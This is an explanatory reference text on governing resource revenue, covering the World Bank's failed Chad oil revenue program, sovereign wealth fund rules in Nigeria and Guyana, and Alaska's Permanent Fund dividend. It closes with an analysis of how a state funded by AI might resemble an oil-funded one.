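A government could easily have evaded this formula by spending 72 dollars of oil money on schools while moving 72 dollars of other money from schools to the army. The agreement therefore compared priority spending with a baseline, the budget for the year before oil revenue began. The formula still did not cover taxes on oil companies' profits. The Bank expected these taxes to begin only in 2014, but they began in 2006.

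The consortium paid the government's share into an escrow account at a bank in London, where the money could be used only on agreed terms. The account belonged to the Chadian state, according to a decree published by Légitchad, but loan repayments to the World Bank and the European Investment Bank came out of it first. The World Bank could also freeze the account if Chad broke the agreement.

A Chadian committee known as the *Collège* had to approve spending from the oil account. Its nine members were a supreme court judge, the directors of the treasury and the regional central bank, two members of the National Assembly and four representatives of civil society. It could review projects but could not enforce its decisions. A presidential decree, the Republic of Chad's *Decree Number 240/PR/MEF/03* (2003), also set out its structure and powers, so the president could redefine the role of the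 committee that was supposed to check his spending.

### How the agreement came apart

The first sign of trouble came in August 2000, soon after the Bank approved the project. The consortium had paid the government a $25 million bonus, and the government spent a large part of it on military equipment. The agreement did not mention the bonus, so this was not a breach, but it showed what the government would do with oil money that the formula did not cover.

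Oil exports began in October 2003, and Déby's position soon became less secure. The war in Sudan's Darfur region spilled into Chad. In 2005 he had the constitution changed so that he could run for a third term. Rebels attacked the capital in 2006 and again in February 2008. The government wanted to spend more on the army, but the revenue law restricted how it could use oil money.

In early 2005 the government asked the Bank to agree to changes in the law. The Bank urged it to give the system time, but on December 29 Chad changed the law. The amendment abolished the Future Generations Fund, whose 36 million dollars went toward the budget deficit, and added security, justice and territorial administration to the priority sectors. The original list, quoted in CEFOD's *Loi n°002/PR/06* (2006), covered health and social affairs, education, infrastructure, rural development, the environment and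 water. The government could then legally buy weapons with money reserved for reducing poverty.

The Bank responded on January 6, 2006, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Chad's Oil Troubles* reports that it suspended $124 million in loans and froze $125 million in the London account. The government did not back down. The amending law is dated January 11, and in April Chad threatened to stop pumping oil unless the Bank released the money. The consortium also stopped paying into the escrow account for a time at the government's request, after getting a waiver from the lenders. One person told the evaluators that the lockbox had turned out to be "made of tissue paper".

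The two sides settled in July. The Bank accepted the end of the Future Generations Fund and resumed lending. In return, the government committed 70 percent of its whole budget to priority programs and promised to create a stabilization fund and support the *Collège* (World Bank 2006). The spending commitment looked stricter than the original law because it covered all revenue instead of only royalties and dividends. But the Bank now had less power to enforce it, and the evaluators could not find out where the 70 percent figure came from.

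In 2007 only about 58 percent of spending went to the priority sectors, mainly because military spending rose sharply. In 2008 the government replaced every member of the *Collège* except the chairman without consulting the groups that some of them were supposed to represent. That September Chad repaid the 65.7 million dollars it still owed on the project's loans, and the Bank ended its role in the country's oil revenue. In a statement reproduced in Climate Diplomacy's *World Bank cancel's oil deal with Chad* (2008), the Bank blamed Chad's failure to meet its commitments. The International Crisis Group says the Bank accepted repayment to avoid a long dispute. According to the evaluation, the Bank had asked for the repayment, so it wanted to leave at least as much as Chad wanted it gone.

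### Why the Bank lost its leverage

*An Obsolescing Bargain in Chad* (Gould and Winters 2007) explains the Bank's position with a theory about foreign investment. Before a company builds a mine or a pipeline, it can walk away, so the host government has to offer good terms. Afterward, the company cannot move what it has built, so the government can demand better terms for itself. The paper combines this theory with a model in which two sides exchange offers, both lose from delay, and the side that loses less from delay gets more.

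In 1999 Chad could earn nothing from its oil without a pipeline, so delay was expensive for it, while the Bank could withdraw and lose little. By 2006 the pipeline was running, and the consortium had invested billions of dollars that would earn nothing if Chad stopped the oil. The companies had originally wanted the Bank to protect them from the government, but they now had good reason to cooperate with it.

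High oil prices weakened the Bank further. Planners had assumed a price of about 15 dollars a barrel, but it averaged 65 from 2004 to 2007. They had expected Chad to receive about 250 million dollars in direct oil revenue from 2005 to 2008, or about 62 million a year. At that rate, the 124 million in loans that the Bank suspended would have equaled two years of oil revenue. Chad's actual oil revenue in 2007 was 1.22 billion, so the loans equaled about five weeks of revenue.

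The loans also became very small relative to the budget. In 2000 the Bank approved three loans and credits for Chad's government totaling 78 million dollars, about 70 percent of the government's revenue that year. The amount Chad repaid in 2008 was about 3 percent of that year's revenue, or two weeks of its oil income. The companies had relied on the threat of withholding future loans, which means little to a government that no longer needs to borrow.

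Sunk costs and high oil prices both weakened the Bank's position, so we can't tell from one case whether either would have been enough on its own. But based on the arithmetic, the Bank would probably have kept considerable leverage if oil had stayed at 15 dollars a barrel.

According to the evaluation, the program failed mainly because the government lacked commitment, and no other design would have met the program's goals without it. This is probably true, but it does not explain much. The Bank wanted a law and an escrow account because it doubted that the government would spend the money well. A rule that works only when the ruler already agrees with it is a weak constraint. *Betting on oil* reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that outside donors are unlikely to build accountability in undemocratic states and may do harm by trying.

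The evaluators also thought the formula was too rigid and suggested softer targets, with stronger reviews as spending moved further from them. This might have improved the quality of spending, which the percentages did not measure. Chad's paved roads grew from 300 to 1,200 kilometers, but classrooms built with oil money cost twice as much as those built from the ordinary budget, and the government built hospitals and clinics without providing staff or medicines. But softer targets would not have restrained a president fighting for his survival, because they would have been even easier to depart from.

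The program may still have done some good. Priority sectors' share of actual spending rose from 49 to 58 percent between 2004 and 2007, and the evaluators think it would probably have been lower without the Bank. They also believe the companies would have built the pipeline anyway because oil prices were high, but a year or two later and with weaker environmental safeguards. Both are judgments by a unit of the Bank about the Bank's own influence, so they deserve some caution. The same unit found that corruption, the rule of law and government effectiveness all got worse.

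The government kept one part of the formula, the 5 percent paid to the producing region, after it abolished the Future Generations Fund, which it had reportedly opposed from the start. Déby seems to have had little reason to stop the payments, since they were small and went to a region where unrest could interrupt the oil.

### The Santiago Principles

Many oil states have since set up sovereign wealth funds under their own rules. The best-known international standard for these funds is the Santiago Principles, a voluntary set of 24 that a group of governments agreed on in Chile in 2008. The principles were mainly meant to reassure Western governments, which worried that foreign state funds would buy companies for political reasons. They call for a sound legal basis, a clear division of roles, audited accounts and publicly disclosed policies on deposits and withdrawals.

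The principles do not limit how much a government may withdraw or require a legislature to approve it. A published rule that let a president take as much as he liked would seem to satisfy the provision on withdrawals. The principles also do not require a fund to publish everything it owns, or forbid a ruler or his relatives to chair it. Funds assess their own compliance, and no one penalizes them for breaking the principles. Libya, Iran and Equatorial Guinea belonged to the group that drafted the principles, which suggests that autocrats did not see them as a threat.

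President José Eduardo dos Santos set up Angola's sovereign wealth fund with 5 billion dollars of oil money, and in 2013 he made his son José Filomeno its chairman. The fund published audited accounts, but it placed most of its money with a company run by Jean-Claude Bastos, the son's business partner. In 2017 journalists working from the leaked Paradise Papers reported that Bastos had earned large fees and that some of the money had gone into projects in which he had an interest. He denied wrongdoing. The fund's rules had not stopped these arrangements, but a new president dismissed the son in January 2018, and in a settlement the next year the government regained control of about 3 billion dollars in assets.

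### Do funds and fiscal rules restrain spending?

International Monetary Fund researchers have reached mixed results on whether funds and fiscal rules steady government spending. Naotaka Sugawara's *From Volatility to Stability in Expenditure* (2014) covered 68 resource-rich countries from 1988 to 2012. Government spending was about 13 percent less volatile in countries with a stabilization fund, which saves money when prices are high and releases it when they fall. *Macroeconomic Stability in Resource-Rich Countries* (2016), by Elva Bova, Paulo Medas and Tigran Poghosyan, covered 48 exporters from 1970 to 2014. Spending tended to rise and fall with commodity prices. Fiscal rules did not significantly reduce this tendency, but better political institutions did.

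Both results can be true, because a fund may reduce swings in spending somewhat without stopping governments from spending more in booms. The first result may also overstate the effect of funds, because cautious governments are more likely to create one and might have spent more steadily than others even without it.

A fund can also grow while a country saves nothing. Suppose a government deposits 100 million dollars in its fund and borrows 100 million to pay for a new palace. It has obeyed a rule about deposits, but its net savings have not changed. A rule that covers only the fund therefore needs a matching limit on borrowing or total spending.

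These studies measure how steady spending is, not whether a ruler answers to anyone. An autocrat could save carefully and use the savings to outlast a revolt. Accountability depends more on who can stop a withdrawal.

### Nigeria's Excess Crude Account

In 2004 Nigeria's government began saving the extra revenue it earned when oil sold above the price assumed in its budget. If the budget assumed 50 dollars a barrel and oil sold for 70, the extra 20 dollars a barrel went into the Excess Crude Account. The account held about 20 billion dollars at the end of 2008 but less than 4 billion by late 2010. Some of this decline was reasonable, since oil prices had collapsed during the financial crisis. But prices then stayed above 100 dollars for most of 2011 to 2014, and the account never came close to its 2008 level. Since 2022 it has held less than half a million dollars.

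The account had a weak legal basis. Nigeria's constitution requires the federal government to share oil revenue with the 36 states and the local governments, and state governors argued in court that holding money back was illegal. A governor could spend a payout at once, but if the money stayed in the account, his state might never receive it, or might receive it only after he had left office. Many powerful people in Nigeria could therefore influence withdrawals, and most of them wanted more money paid out.

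The legislature was no more effective. In 2018 President Muhammadu Buhari approved paying $496 million from the account for military aircraft and told the National Assembly afterward. Some senators called for his impeachment, but he won reelection the next year. As in Chad, the government cited security as its reason for breaking the normal procedure, and a government can nearly always find a real threat to cite.

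### Guyana's fund

Guyana, a South American democracy with competitive elections, exported its first oil in 2020. Its oil income goes into a Natural Resource Fund held abroad. Parliament has to approve withdrawals as part of the budget, and the finance minister can go to prison for failing to publish deposits. The government may withdraw a share of the previous year's deposits, and the share falls as deposits rise.

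The government has already loosened this rule. Under a 2021 law, it could take all of the first 500 million dollars deposited in the previous year, 75 percent of the next 500 million, 50 percent of the third and smaller shares after that. In early 2024 parliament changed this to all of the first billion, 95 percent of the second and 90 percent of the third. Deposits in 2024 were about 2.57 billion dollars, so the limit for 2025 was

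1,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 + 0.90 × 570 = 2,463 million dollars,

or 96 percent of the deposits. The 2025 budget used the full amount. The old schedule would have allowed only about 1.28 billion. Because the limit depends on the previous year's deposits, the high oil prices of 2026 should also raise what the government may spend in 2027.

A poor country has good reasons to build roads and hospitals now instead of saving for descendants who will probably be richer. Guyana's government also changed its rule openly and by law, unlike Buhari, who approved the spending first. But the rule did not force the government to give up anything it wanted. The governing party won 36 of 65 seats in the September 2025 election, so it can change the schedule again without opposition votes.

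### When a rule can bind

Outside enforcement can work while a government needs the enforcer and the money passes through foreign accounts. Chad's oil money did so as long as the consortium paid into the London account, but the government stopped needing its lenders once oil revenue dwarfed their loans. Any outsider whose leverage comes from building something faces this problem. The European Union, another lender, tried to talk Chad out of selling some of its crude oil directly, but the oil companies quickly accepted the plan. According to the International Crisis Group, the EU gave up in 2010 and, like the World Bank, accepted repayment of its loans.

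Publishing financial information helps only if someone can act on it. Evaluators judged Chad's reporting of oil revenue to be almost unique in Africa and close to the best international practice, although the government's spending remained opaque. Chadians could therefore find out how much their government earned from oil, but they could not vote it out. Norwegians can vote out theirs, so ministers face a political risk when withdrawals from the oil fund are published. Guyana's voters can too, though it is too early to say whether they will punish a government for withdrawing too much.

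A rule also lasts longer if it is hard to rewrite. A constitution can make rewriting harder by requiring a two-thirds majority or a second vote after an election, but Déby's change to the term limits shows that such procedures do little when one man controls them. The ruler has to face consequences from someone he cannot replace, such as a rival party that may win the next election.

The most important condition therefore seems to be that someone with independent power loses when the ruler takes the money and can refuse to let him have it. Members of the *Collège* could object, but the president could replace them. Nigeria's governors had real power but gained from withdrawals. The World Bank briefly considered giving people a stake by paying part of the oil revenue directly to Chadian households, but rejected the idea as impractical and too great an intrusion on Chad's sovereignty.

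## Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska pays part of the income from its oil wealth directly to households, an idea that the World Bank rejected for Chad. Nearly every resident, including children, has received a yearly dividend since 1982. Alaska also abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and has no statewide sales tax, so most voters receive money from the state government but pay it little tax. Norway spends its oil money only through the budget. Supporters of dividends hope that people who receive a check will protect the public wealth that funds it, and Alaska has paid dividends long enough for us to examine whether they do.

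### From an oil windfall to a yearly check

Oil companies discovered a huge field at Prudhoe Bay, on Alaska's northern coast, in the late 1960s. The state quickly spent an early windfall of nearly $900 million (Jones and Marinescu 2022, *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*). In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar mineral income into a Permanent Fund. The state may invest the fund's principal but not spend it. The amendment let the legislature decide how to use the earnings and did not mention dividends.

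The legislature first planned to pay each adult 50 dollars for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959, so a resident of 21 years would have received 1,050 dollars and a newcomer 50. In June 1982 the US Supreme Court ruled that the plan violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The state then paid everyone 1,000 dollars.

Later dividends followed a formula in state law:

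total paid = 0.5 × 0.21 × the fund's earnings over the last five years

Twenty-one percent of five years' earnings is about one average year's earnings, so residents shared roughly half of what the fund earned in an average year. Jones and Marinescu describe the dividend as about 10 percent of average returns, but it is about 10 percent of the five-year total. In 2026 the formula called for about $2.4 billion in dividends, which implies average earnings of about $4.6 billion a year.

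The payments have varied widely. *A Stimulus Checks Program That Paid $3,284 in Recent Years* (Loria, 2026) gives the amounts for 2022 to 2024.

| Year | Payment per person | |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | First dividend |
| 1984 | $331 | Smallest before adjusting for inflation |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Last payment under the formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | After the governor's veto |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Includes energy relief |
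| 2023 | $1,312 | |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Includes energy relief |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Smallest after adjusting for inflation |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Includes $200 of energy relief |

### Dividends, services and taxes since 2016

Oil prices fell sharply in the mid-2010s, and Alaska began running large deficits. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend, which no governor had done before. A state senator and two former legislators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the legislature has to approve money for the dividend each year, as it does for other spending, and that the governor can veto it. The state constitution generally forbids setting revenue aside for a particular purpose in advance, and the court found that the 1976 amendment made no exception for dividends. The dividend formula is still in the law, but the legislature doesn't have to follow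 it.

In 2018 the legislature limited how much the state could take from the fund each year, and the limit is now 5 percent of the fund's average value over five earlier years. The state began using this money for public services as well as dividends, so a larger dividend now leaves less of it for services. The law did not settle how to divide the money between the two.

The fund has since become more important to the state budget than oil. It reached 91.9 billion dollars in 2026 and provided 3.8 billion, or about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue (Alaska News, *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state*, 2026). The withdrawal rose to 4 billion for the budget year that began in July 2026 (Alaska News, *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year*, 2026). The table compares that withdrawal with the estimated cost of three possible dividends (Sabbatini, *$1,200 dividend, $144M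 education funding boost in compromise state budget*).

| Dividend | Total cost | Share of the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $674 million | 17% |
| $1,500 | $992 million | 25% |
| $3,650 (the formula) | $2.4 billion | 60% |

Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed the formula dividend in his budget for that year, which would have left a deficit of $1.5 billion. In January 2026 he also proposed a fiscal plan with a sales tax of 4 percent in summer and 2 percent in winter. It would have been the first general statewide tax since 1980 (Juneau Empire, *Alaska governor debuts fiscal plan, including statewide sales tax and guaranteed PFD*, 2026). Legislators rejected the plan, which also included higher oil taxes and a constitutional guarantee for the dividend.

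The war with Iran then raised oil prices. An early House draft had set the dividend at zero as a placeholder, but in April a committee voted 6–5 to pay the full formula amount, according to the Juneau Independent. The plan needed $1.4 billion from the state's main savings account, which legislators can use only with a three-quarters vote in each chamber (KTOO's *House committee OKs $3,800 dividend that would spend half of state savings*, 2026). Neal Foster, the Democrat who cast the deciding vote, objected that cutting dividends took money from poor and middle-income people without requiring anything from high earners or oil companies. Bert Stedman, a Republican senator, wanted to repair dilapidated schools instead.

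The House eventually approved a dividend of $1,500 and the Senate $1,000. Negotiators settled on $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs, along with $144 million more for education. That money would have added about $225 to each check. The Miami Herald reported that the House passed the compromise 21 to 19, with the minority asking for larger payments. In October the state began paying nearly 600,000 people.

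High oil prices have postponed Alaska's budget problem. Legislators based the budget on $75 a barrel when Alaskan oil was selling for about $116, and by October analysts expected a surplus of nearly $1 billion. But KYUK's *Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins pitches himself as a changemaker in Alaska governor’s race* (2026) put the long-term deficit at about $2 billion a year. Kreiss-Tomkins, who won the November election for governor, favored two smaller tax changes, one affecting a privately owned oil company and the other out-of-state businesses. Together they would raise at most $165 million, or about 8 percent of the deficit.

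Alaska's politicians have therefore found it easier to cut payments to residents than to tax them. A resident loses as much from a 1,000-dollar cut to an expected dividend as from a flat tax of 1,000 dollars, but the state can make the cut without tax returns or collectors, and residents cannot withhold the money.

Alaska's voters argue about public spending every year, partly because they can see how much a school program takes out of their own dividend check. A simple version of the rentier-state theory would predict that they had lost interest. Their continued interest is consistent with the experiments in Ghana and Uganda, where people were as willing to hold the government to account for oil money as for taxes.

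### Work and poverty

Jones and Marinescu tested whether the dividend made Alaskans work less. Almost everyone in the state receives it, so they compared Alaska with a synthetic control, a mix of other states weighted to resemble it in 1977–81 in employment, age, sex, education and industry. For employment, the mix was Utah, Wyoming, Washington, Nevada, Montana and Minnesota. They estimated the dividend's effect as the average gap between Alaska and this mix from 1982 to 2014.

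| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with a job | +0.1 points | −3.0 to +3.3 |
| Share working part-time | +1.8 points | +0.4 to +3.2 |
| Share working or looking for work | +1.2 points | −1.9 to +4.2 |
| Weekly hours of people with jobs | −0.8 hours | −1.8 to +0.2 |

The mix matched Alaska less well before 1982 for the last two outcomes, so those estimates deserve less weight. Jones and Marinescu checked how often such gaps arise by chance by repeating the comparison 1,836 times, pretending that other states had introduced a dividend or that it had started in other years. About 94 percent of these comparisons produced a larger gap in employment than Alaska's, but only 2 percent produced a larger gap in part-time work.

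Part-time work rose by 17 percent. Some full-time workers may have cut their hours, or people who would otherwise not have worked may have taken part-time jobs. The increase was largest among married women, at 3.5 percentage points.

Research on lottery winners suggests that extra income the size of the dividend would by itself lower the share of people with jobs by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think Alaskans' spending of the dividend created enough local jobs to offset this fall. Their explanation is plausible, but their evidence cannot establish it, because the confidence interval for the dividend's effect on employment includes a fall of 1.7 points. Alaska also abolished its income tax two years before the first dividend, which may have encouraged people to work and hidden some of the dividend's effect.

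The study is good evidence that a modest universal payment does not cause employment to collapse. The average family received about 3,900 dollars a year, far too little to live on, so the study is much weaker evidence of how people would respond to a payment that could replace their wages. This limits what we can infer from Alaska about proposals for dividends from AI.

Researchers have also linked the dividend to lower poverty. An equal payment raises a poor family's income by a larger percentage than a rich one's, and economists consider dividend cuts similar to a regressive tax, according to KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). In 2026 residents received $1,200 each, $2,450 less than the formula dividend of $3,650. A family of four received $9,800 less, which is about 25 percent of a $40,000 income but about 5 percent of a $200,000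 one. A poor family may still benefit from a cut if the state uses the money to keep its school open, but it would probably do better if richer residents paid for the school through an income tax.

### Whether recipients guard the fund

Jay Hammond, the governor when Alaska created the fund and the dividend, hoped that residents would defend the fund if it paid them every year. The fund's survival and growth seem to support his idea, but people can want a large dividend without wanting the state to preserve the fund, and these two aims have conflicted since 2016.

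Residents value the check. In a 2017 survey that Jones and Marinescu cite, 40 percent of Alaskans said dividends had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference in their lives over the previous five years. Dunleavy won the 2018 governor's race after promising full dividends. He proposed the formula amount in all eight of his budgets, but the legislature always approved less. Recipients have had enough influence to keep some dividend every year, but not the full amount.

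The fund's principal has had stronger protection, mainly from the constitution. Legislators can spend only the earnings reserve, a separate account for the fund's realized profits. Spending from it takes just a majority vote and the governor's consent. In June 2026 the fund held about 89 billion dollars. After two years of planned transfers, about 6.2 billion would remain in the reserve, according to figures in KTOO's *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* (2026), so legislators could spend only about 7 percent of the fund without the voters' approval. We can't tell whether dividend recipients would have protected the other 93 percent if the constitution had not.

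The 2026 candidates for governor disagreed about whether large dividends threaten the fund. Republican Bernadette Wilson wanted to follow the formula even if it paid only $25 in a bad year, and accused politicians of using the money as a slush fund. Kreiss-Tomkins replied that a $4,000 dividend would use up the fund, leaving no money for dividends decades later (KYUK's *3 takeaways from Alaska’s gubernatorial Debate for the State*, 2026).

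This reference's own rough calculation supports part of his warning. If the state covered its 2-billion-dollar deficit from the fund, the yearly withdrawal would rise from 4 billion to 6 billion. If the fund earned 5 percent after inflation, it would make about 4.6 billion in the first year and shrink by 1.4 billion. With the same withdrawal every year, it would be empty after about 30 years. But the earnings reserve would run out much sooner, and the constitution would then stop the state from spending the principal. The more immediate danger is therefore a sudden loss of money for both dividends and services. Wilson could avoid this by cutting services, but she would have to cut nearly 2 billion dollars from an unrestricted budget of about 7 billion.

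Kreiss-Tomkins won the election, and KYUK's *Alaska elects Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins governor* (2026) reports that he plans a "moderate" dividend and a constitutional limit on withdrawals. His win suggests that many voters will accept a smaller check, although they also had other reasons to choose him, including education. Some defenders of the dividend want it protected too. Keithley (2026) argues in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment* that an amendment protecting only the fund would secure the government's revenue and leave families' dividends exposed. He wants the constitution to guarantee the dividend and cap state spending as well.

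Walker, the former governor, ran again in 2026 and offered to end the program with a single payment of $10,000 to each eligible resident. This would have cost about $6.2 billion, nearly everything left in the earnings reserve. Each payment would have equaled ten years of dividends at $1,000 a year, but less than three years of dividends under the formula. Someone who planned to leave Alaska soon would have had good reason to take the offer, even if it weakened the fund. Walker was not among the four candidates in November, so voters did not decide on the offer.

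People who receive no direct benefit from a larger check also have reasons to protect the fund. Gary Stevens, the president of the state senate, described the services the fund pays for as another kind of dividend, because Alaskans would otherwise face an income or sales tax. The dividend probably makes residents watch the fund more closely. But Norway has protected its fund without paying dividends, and in Alaska the defenders of large checks have often asked to spend savings.

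### Protections that come from outside the state

Alaskans can move to another state if they dislike how theirs is run, and for over a decade more people have left Alaska than moved there. The option to leave limits how badly the state can treat them, but it also weakens their stake in the fund. Residents who leave lose their dividends and cannot sell their share, so someone who expects to leave in three years gains little from money the state saves for the next generation.

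Although their state government requires little of them, Alaskans still pay federal taxes, including income tax on the dividend, and federal money pays for many services in the state. Alaska's elections also do not depend on whether the state government needs voters' money or work. A governor who lost an election could not use the Alaska National Guard to stay in power, because the president can take command of it and federal courts can intervene.

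An autocrat who paid a dividend could stop paying his critics, much as Bahrain has revoked the citizenship of people it considers disloyal. Alaska's legislature can reduce everyone's payment, but when it tried to pay long-term residents more than newcomers, the US Supreme Court struck down the plan before the first checks went out.

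## How closely an AI-funded state would resemble an oil-funded one

Alaska's government can manage without taxing its residents' wages, but employers still want their labor, and so do the other states they could move to. An AI-funded state would differ if its income came from systems that could do its citizens' jobs. Since 2025 several writers have argued that such a state would have as little reason to look after its people as the worst oil-funded ones. The comparison is useful, but some of these writers exaggerate how badly oil states treat their citizens. The resemblance would also depend heavily on whether the government taxes AI companies, owns them or holds shares in them through a fund.

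### The argument that AI would work like oil

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that governments serve people's interests partly because people vote and partly because governments can't function without them. They think the second reason may matter more. For example, a government that needs skilled workers builds schools, and they believe such investment helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations. AI could gradually remove this need for people, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

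Governments depend on their citizens for taxes, among other things, and AI could weaken that dependence. If AI systems produce much of a country's output, they will also generate much of its tax revenue, and the government will have less reason to invest in people. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as an existing example of this.

A government also depends on its soldiers and police. It can't mistreat them or the communities they come from too badly, because these forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both restraints, and might let a government stop protests before they grew.

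The law also depends on people to write it, interpret it and use judgment in enforcing it. If AI systems took over much of this work, Kulveit and colleagues expect that laws could become too complex for citizens to use without help from AI.

A government could tax AI and share the money, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this may only move the problem. Citizens who live on state payments no longer fund the government, and the government gains power over them by controlling their income.

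Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named their version of the argument after the resource curse. In *The Intelligence Curse: An Essay Series* (2025), they predict that companies will stop hiring junior office workers and then lay off more senior ones, until governments and companies no longer have a financial reason to invest in ordinary people. They expect this curse to be stronger than the one from oil. Oil runs out, which gives a government like Saudi Arabia's a reason to prepare its people for other work, whereas AI keeps improving. An oil state also needs people to staff its army and ministries, and AI could eventually replace many of them. Drago and Laine don't think this outcome is inevitable. They want stronger democratic institutions and AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them.

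Oil-funded states show a weaker link between taxes and representation than this argument requires, though they support other parts of it better. Saudi Arabia introduced taxes without giving taxpayers a say, and Kuwaitis elected a parliament for decades while oil paid for most of their government.

The point about security forces is stronger. The shah of Iran fell after many of his conscripts deserted, and even Bahrain's rulers, who recruited police abroad, needed men who were willing to shoot. No oil-funded ruler has been able to do without such men, so we can't learn from these states how a ruler would behave if he didn't need them. Kuwait's human judges, by contrast, gave little protection to the former deputies whom its courts sent to prison. Replacing judges with AI would matter most where courts are now independent.

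### Critics of the intelligence curse

One critic of the essays rejected the usual account of the resource curse. The critic said that Norway and Congo, which the argument uses as examples, differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove that good institutions saved Norway. In reply, the essays' defenders quoted scholars who hold that a state's source of revenue shapes its institutions. Karl, who studied Venezuela, wrote that the revenues a state collects, and how it collects and uses them, define its nature. Miguel Centeno described how Peru's government in the nineteenth century lived on exports of guano, a fertilizer made from bird droppings. It abolished a tax on its people in 1855, borrowed heavily, and never had to build an efficient administration.

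The critic has the better case here. Quoting scholars who believe in the curse does not answer the objection that the countries differ in other ways. The statistical evidence mainly concerns autocracies and shows little sign that oil brings down established democracies. Karl also made an exception for countries that had built capable states before they began exporting the resource, which would include the United States and most other rich democracies. But these democracies still rely on taxpayers and workers, and nobody knows how they would fare if they didn't.

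Another critic thought the essays gave too much weight to slow economic effects. In the critic's view, people are more likely to lose control of their governments through a coup, propaganda or lobbying that uses AI. The reply was that coups and lobbying with AI become much easier once people's work no longer matters, but that propaganda is a separate danger, which the essays mention only in passing. Events in Kuwait partly support both sides. The emir closed parliament suddenly and by decree, but oil income helps explain why he could do so with few consequences for himself. The critic's distinction still matters in practice, because preventing a coup takes quite different measures from keeping people employed.

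Another objection is that unemployment is a minor worry, because AI able to do every job could also create biological or chemical weapons, and humans might lose control of it. Defenders of the comparison accept that these dangers are real, but reply that AI that obeys its owners could still help a few of them take power. The history of oil states can't show which danger is more urgent, because oil has no goals and can't disobey its owners.

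### Well-paid citizens without a say

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) repeats the comparison with oil states to argue for a tax on AI. It says that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman earn most of their income from oil, and that most of their citizens "live in abject poverty". The claim about poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The Saudi government, for example, spends heavily on salaries, housing and subsidies for its citizens.

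The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received just over $8,000 in resource income per person per year between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each from the 1970s on. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109, and a small circle around the president kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to fear of revolt, which gives a ruler reason to spend on people who could threaten him.

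An AI-funded state might therefore resemble Oman or Kuwait, where the government pays its citizens well but can ignore them on other matters. It could also resemble Equatorial Guinea, which is the outcome Drago and Laine expect in autocracies, because surveillance and armed drones would make revolts less dangerous to rulers. This is plausible, but rulers may have reasons other than fear of revolt to be generous. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar have spent lavishly on their citizens without facing a mass uprising, partly because they have few citizens and so much money that they give up little by being generous.

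### Taxing private AI companies

A state that taxes private AI companies would be in a similar position to oil-producing states before the 1970s, when Western companies owned the equipment and could choose which country to report their profits in. AI companies have even more freedom to do this because, while an oilfield can't be moved, they can assign the rights to their software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country.

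Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how productive AI would have to become to fund a payment to the public worth 11 percent of GDP. In the United States, that would be about 12,000 dollars a year for each adult. The answer depends heavily on public capture, the share of AI rents that the public receives through taxes, ownership or other claims. If we keep Nayebi's other central assumptions, the formula reduces to

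required productivity = 5.6 × (0.145 / public capture)^0.66

Productivity here means how many times more productive AI makes the tasks machines can do, compared with automation before AI. The US federal government actually collects an estimated 0.145 of corporate profits in tax. At that rate, AI would have to multiply productivity by 5.6, but if the public share of profits rose to one-third, 3.2 would be enough.

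Nayebi also gives results for other countries, using their ordinary business tax rates as rough stand-ins for public capture. Norway's 22 percent rate gives a requirement of 4.2. But Norway taxes oil companies at 78 percent, which would lower the requirement to about 1.8. It can tax them so heavily partly because they can't move the oil fields. If Norway taxed AI companies at 78 percent, many would probably move their profits abroad unless other countries did the same.

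The calculation relies on uncertain assumptions, including that operating costs take 60 percent of AI rents and that machines can do 42 percent of tasks. It also covers only whether a government could afford the payment, while oil states raise the political question of whether it would choose to pay.

Irwin and colleagues propose to tax AI where people use it, so that companies gain less by moving their profits. AI language models process text in tokens, which are short pieces of words, and companies commonly charge by the token. A token tax would add a percentage to the bill, which the company would owe to the government. The cloud companies that run the models would check the token counts. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would audit the model from the inside.

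A token tax resembles an oil royalty because the company owes it even if it reports no profit. Countries without AI companies of their own could also collect it. However, Irwin and colleagues would tax only AI sales to final consumers and exempt sales between businesses, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurance company that replaced its claims staff with AI would pay no token tax, so the tax would miss much of the AI that displaces workers.

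*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy in which foreigners hold the rent from AI. A levy at the source captures this rent, but a tax on robots as hardware does not, even when robots also earn a rent, because the robots' rent comes from their design and software. In the main version of the model, the AI rent is assumed to be about an eighth of output, since the leading AI companies still lose money and competition could eliminate the rent if rival AI models became interchangeable.

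Many countries would import most of their AI, which would make them more like oil importers than oil-funded states. They could lose jobs to AI without receiving much of the rent. Technology companies now offer these governments "sovereign AI", meaning data centers, cloud services and models that a country can call its own. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) compares these deals with the old oil concessions. In its disputes with Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company used complicated royalty formulas that let it offer compromises on money while keeping control of the oil. New contracts in the 1970s gave oil-producing countries more formal authority, but some governments knew too little about the companies' operations to use it.

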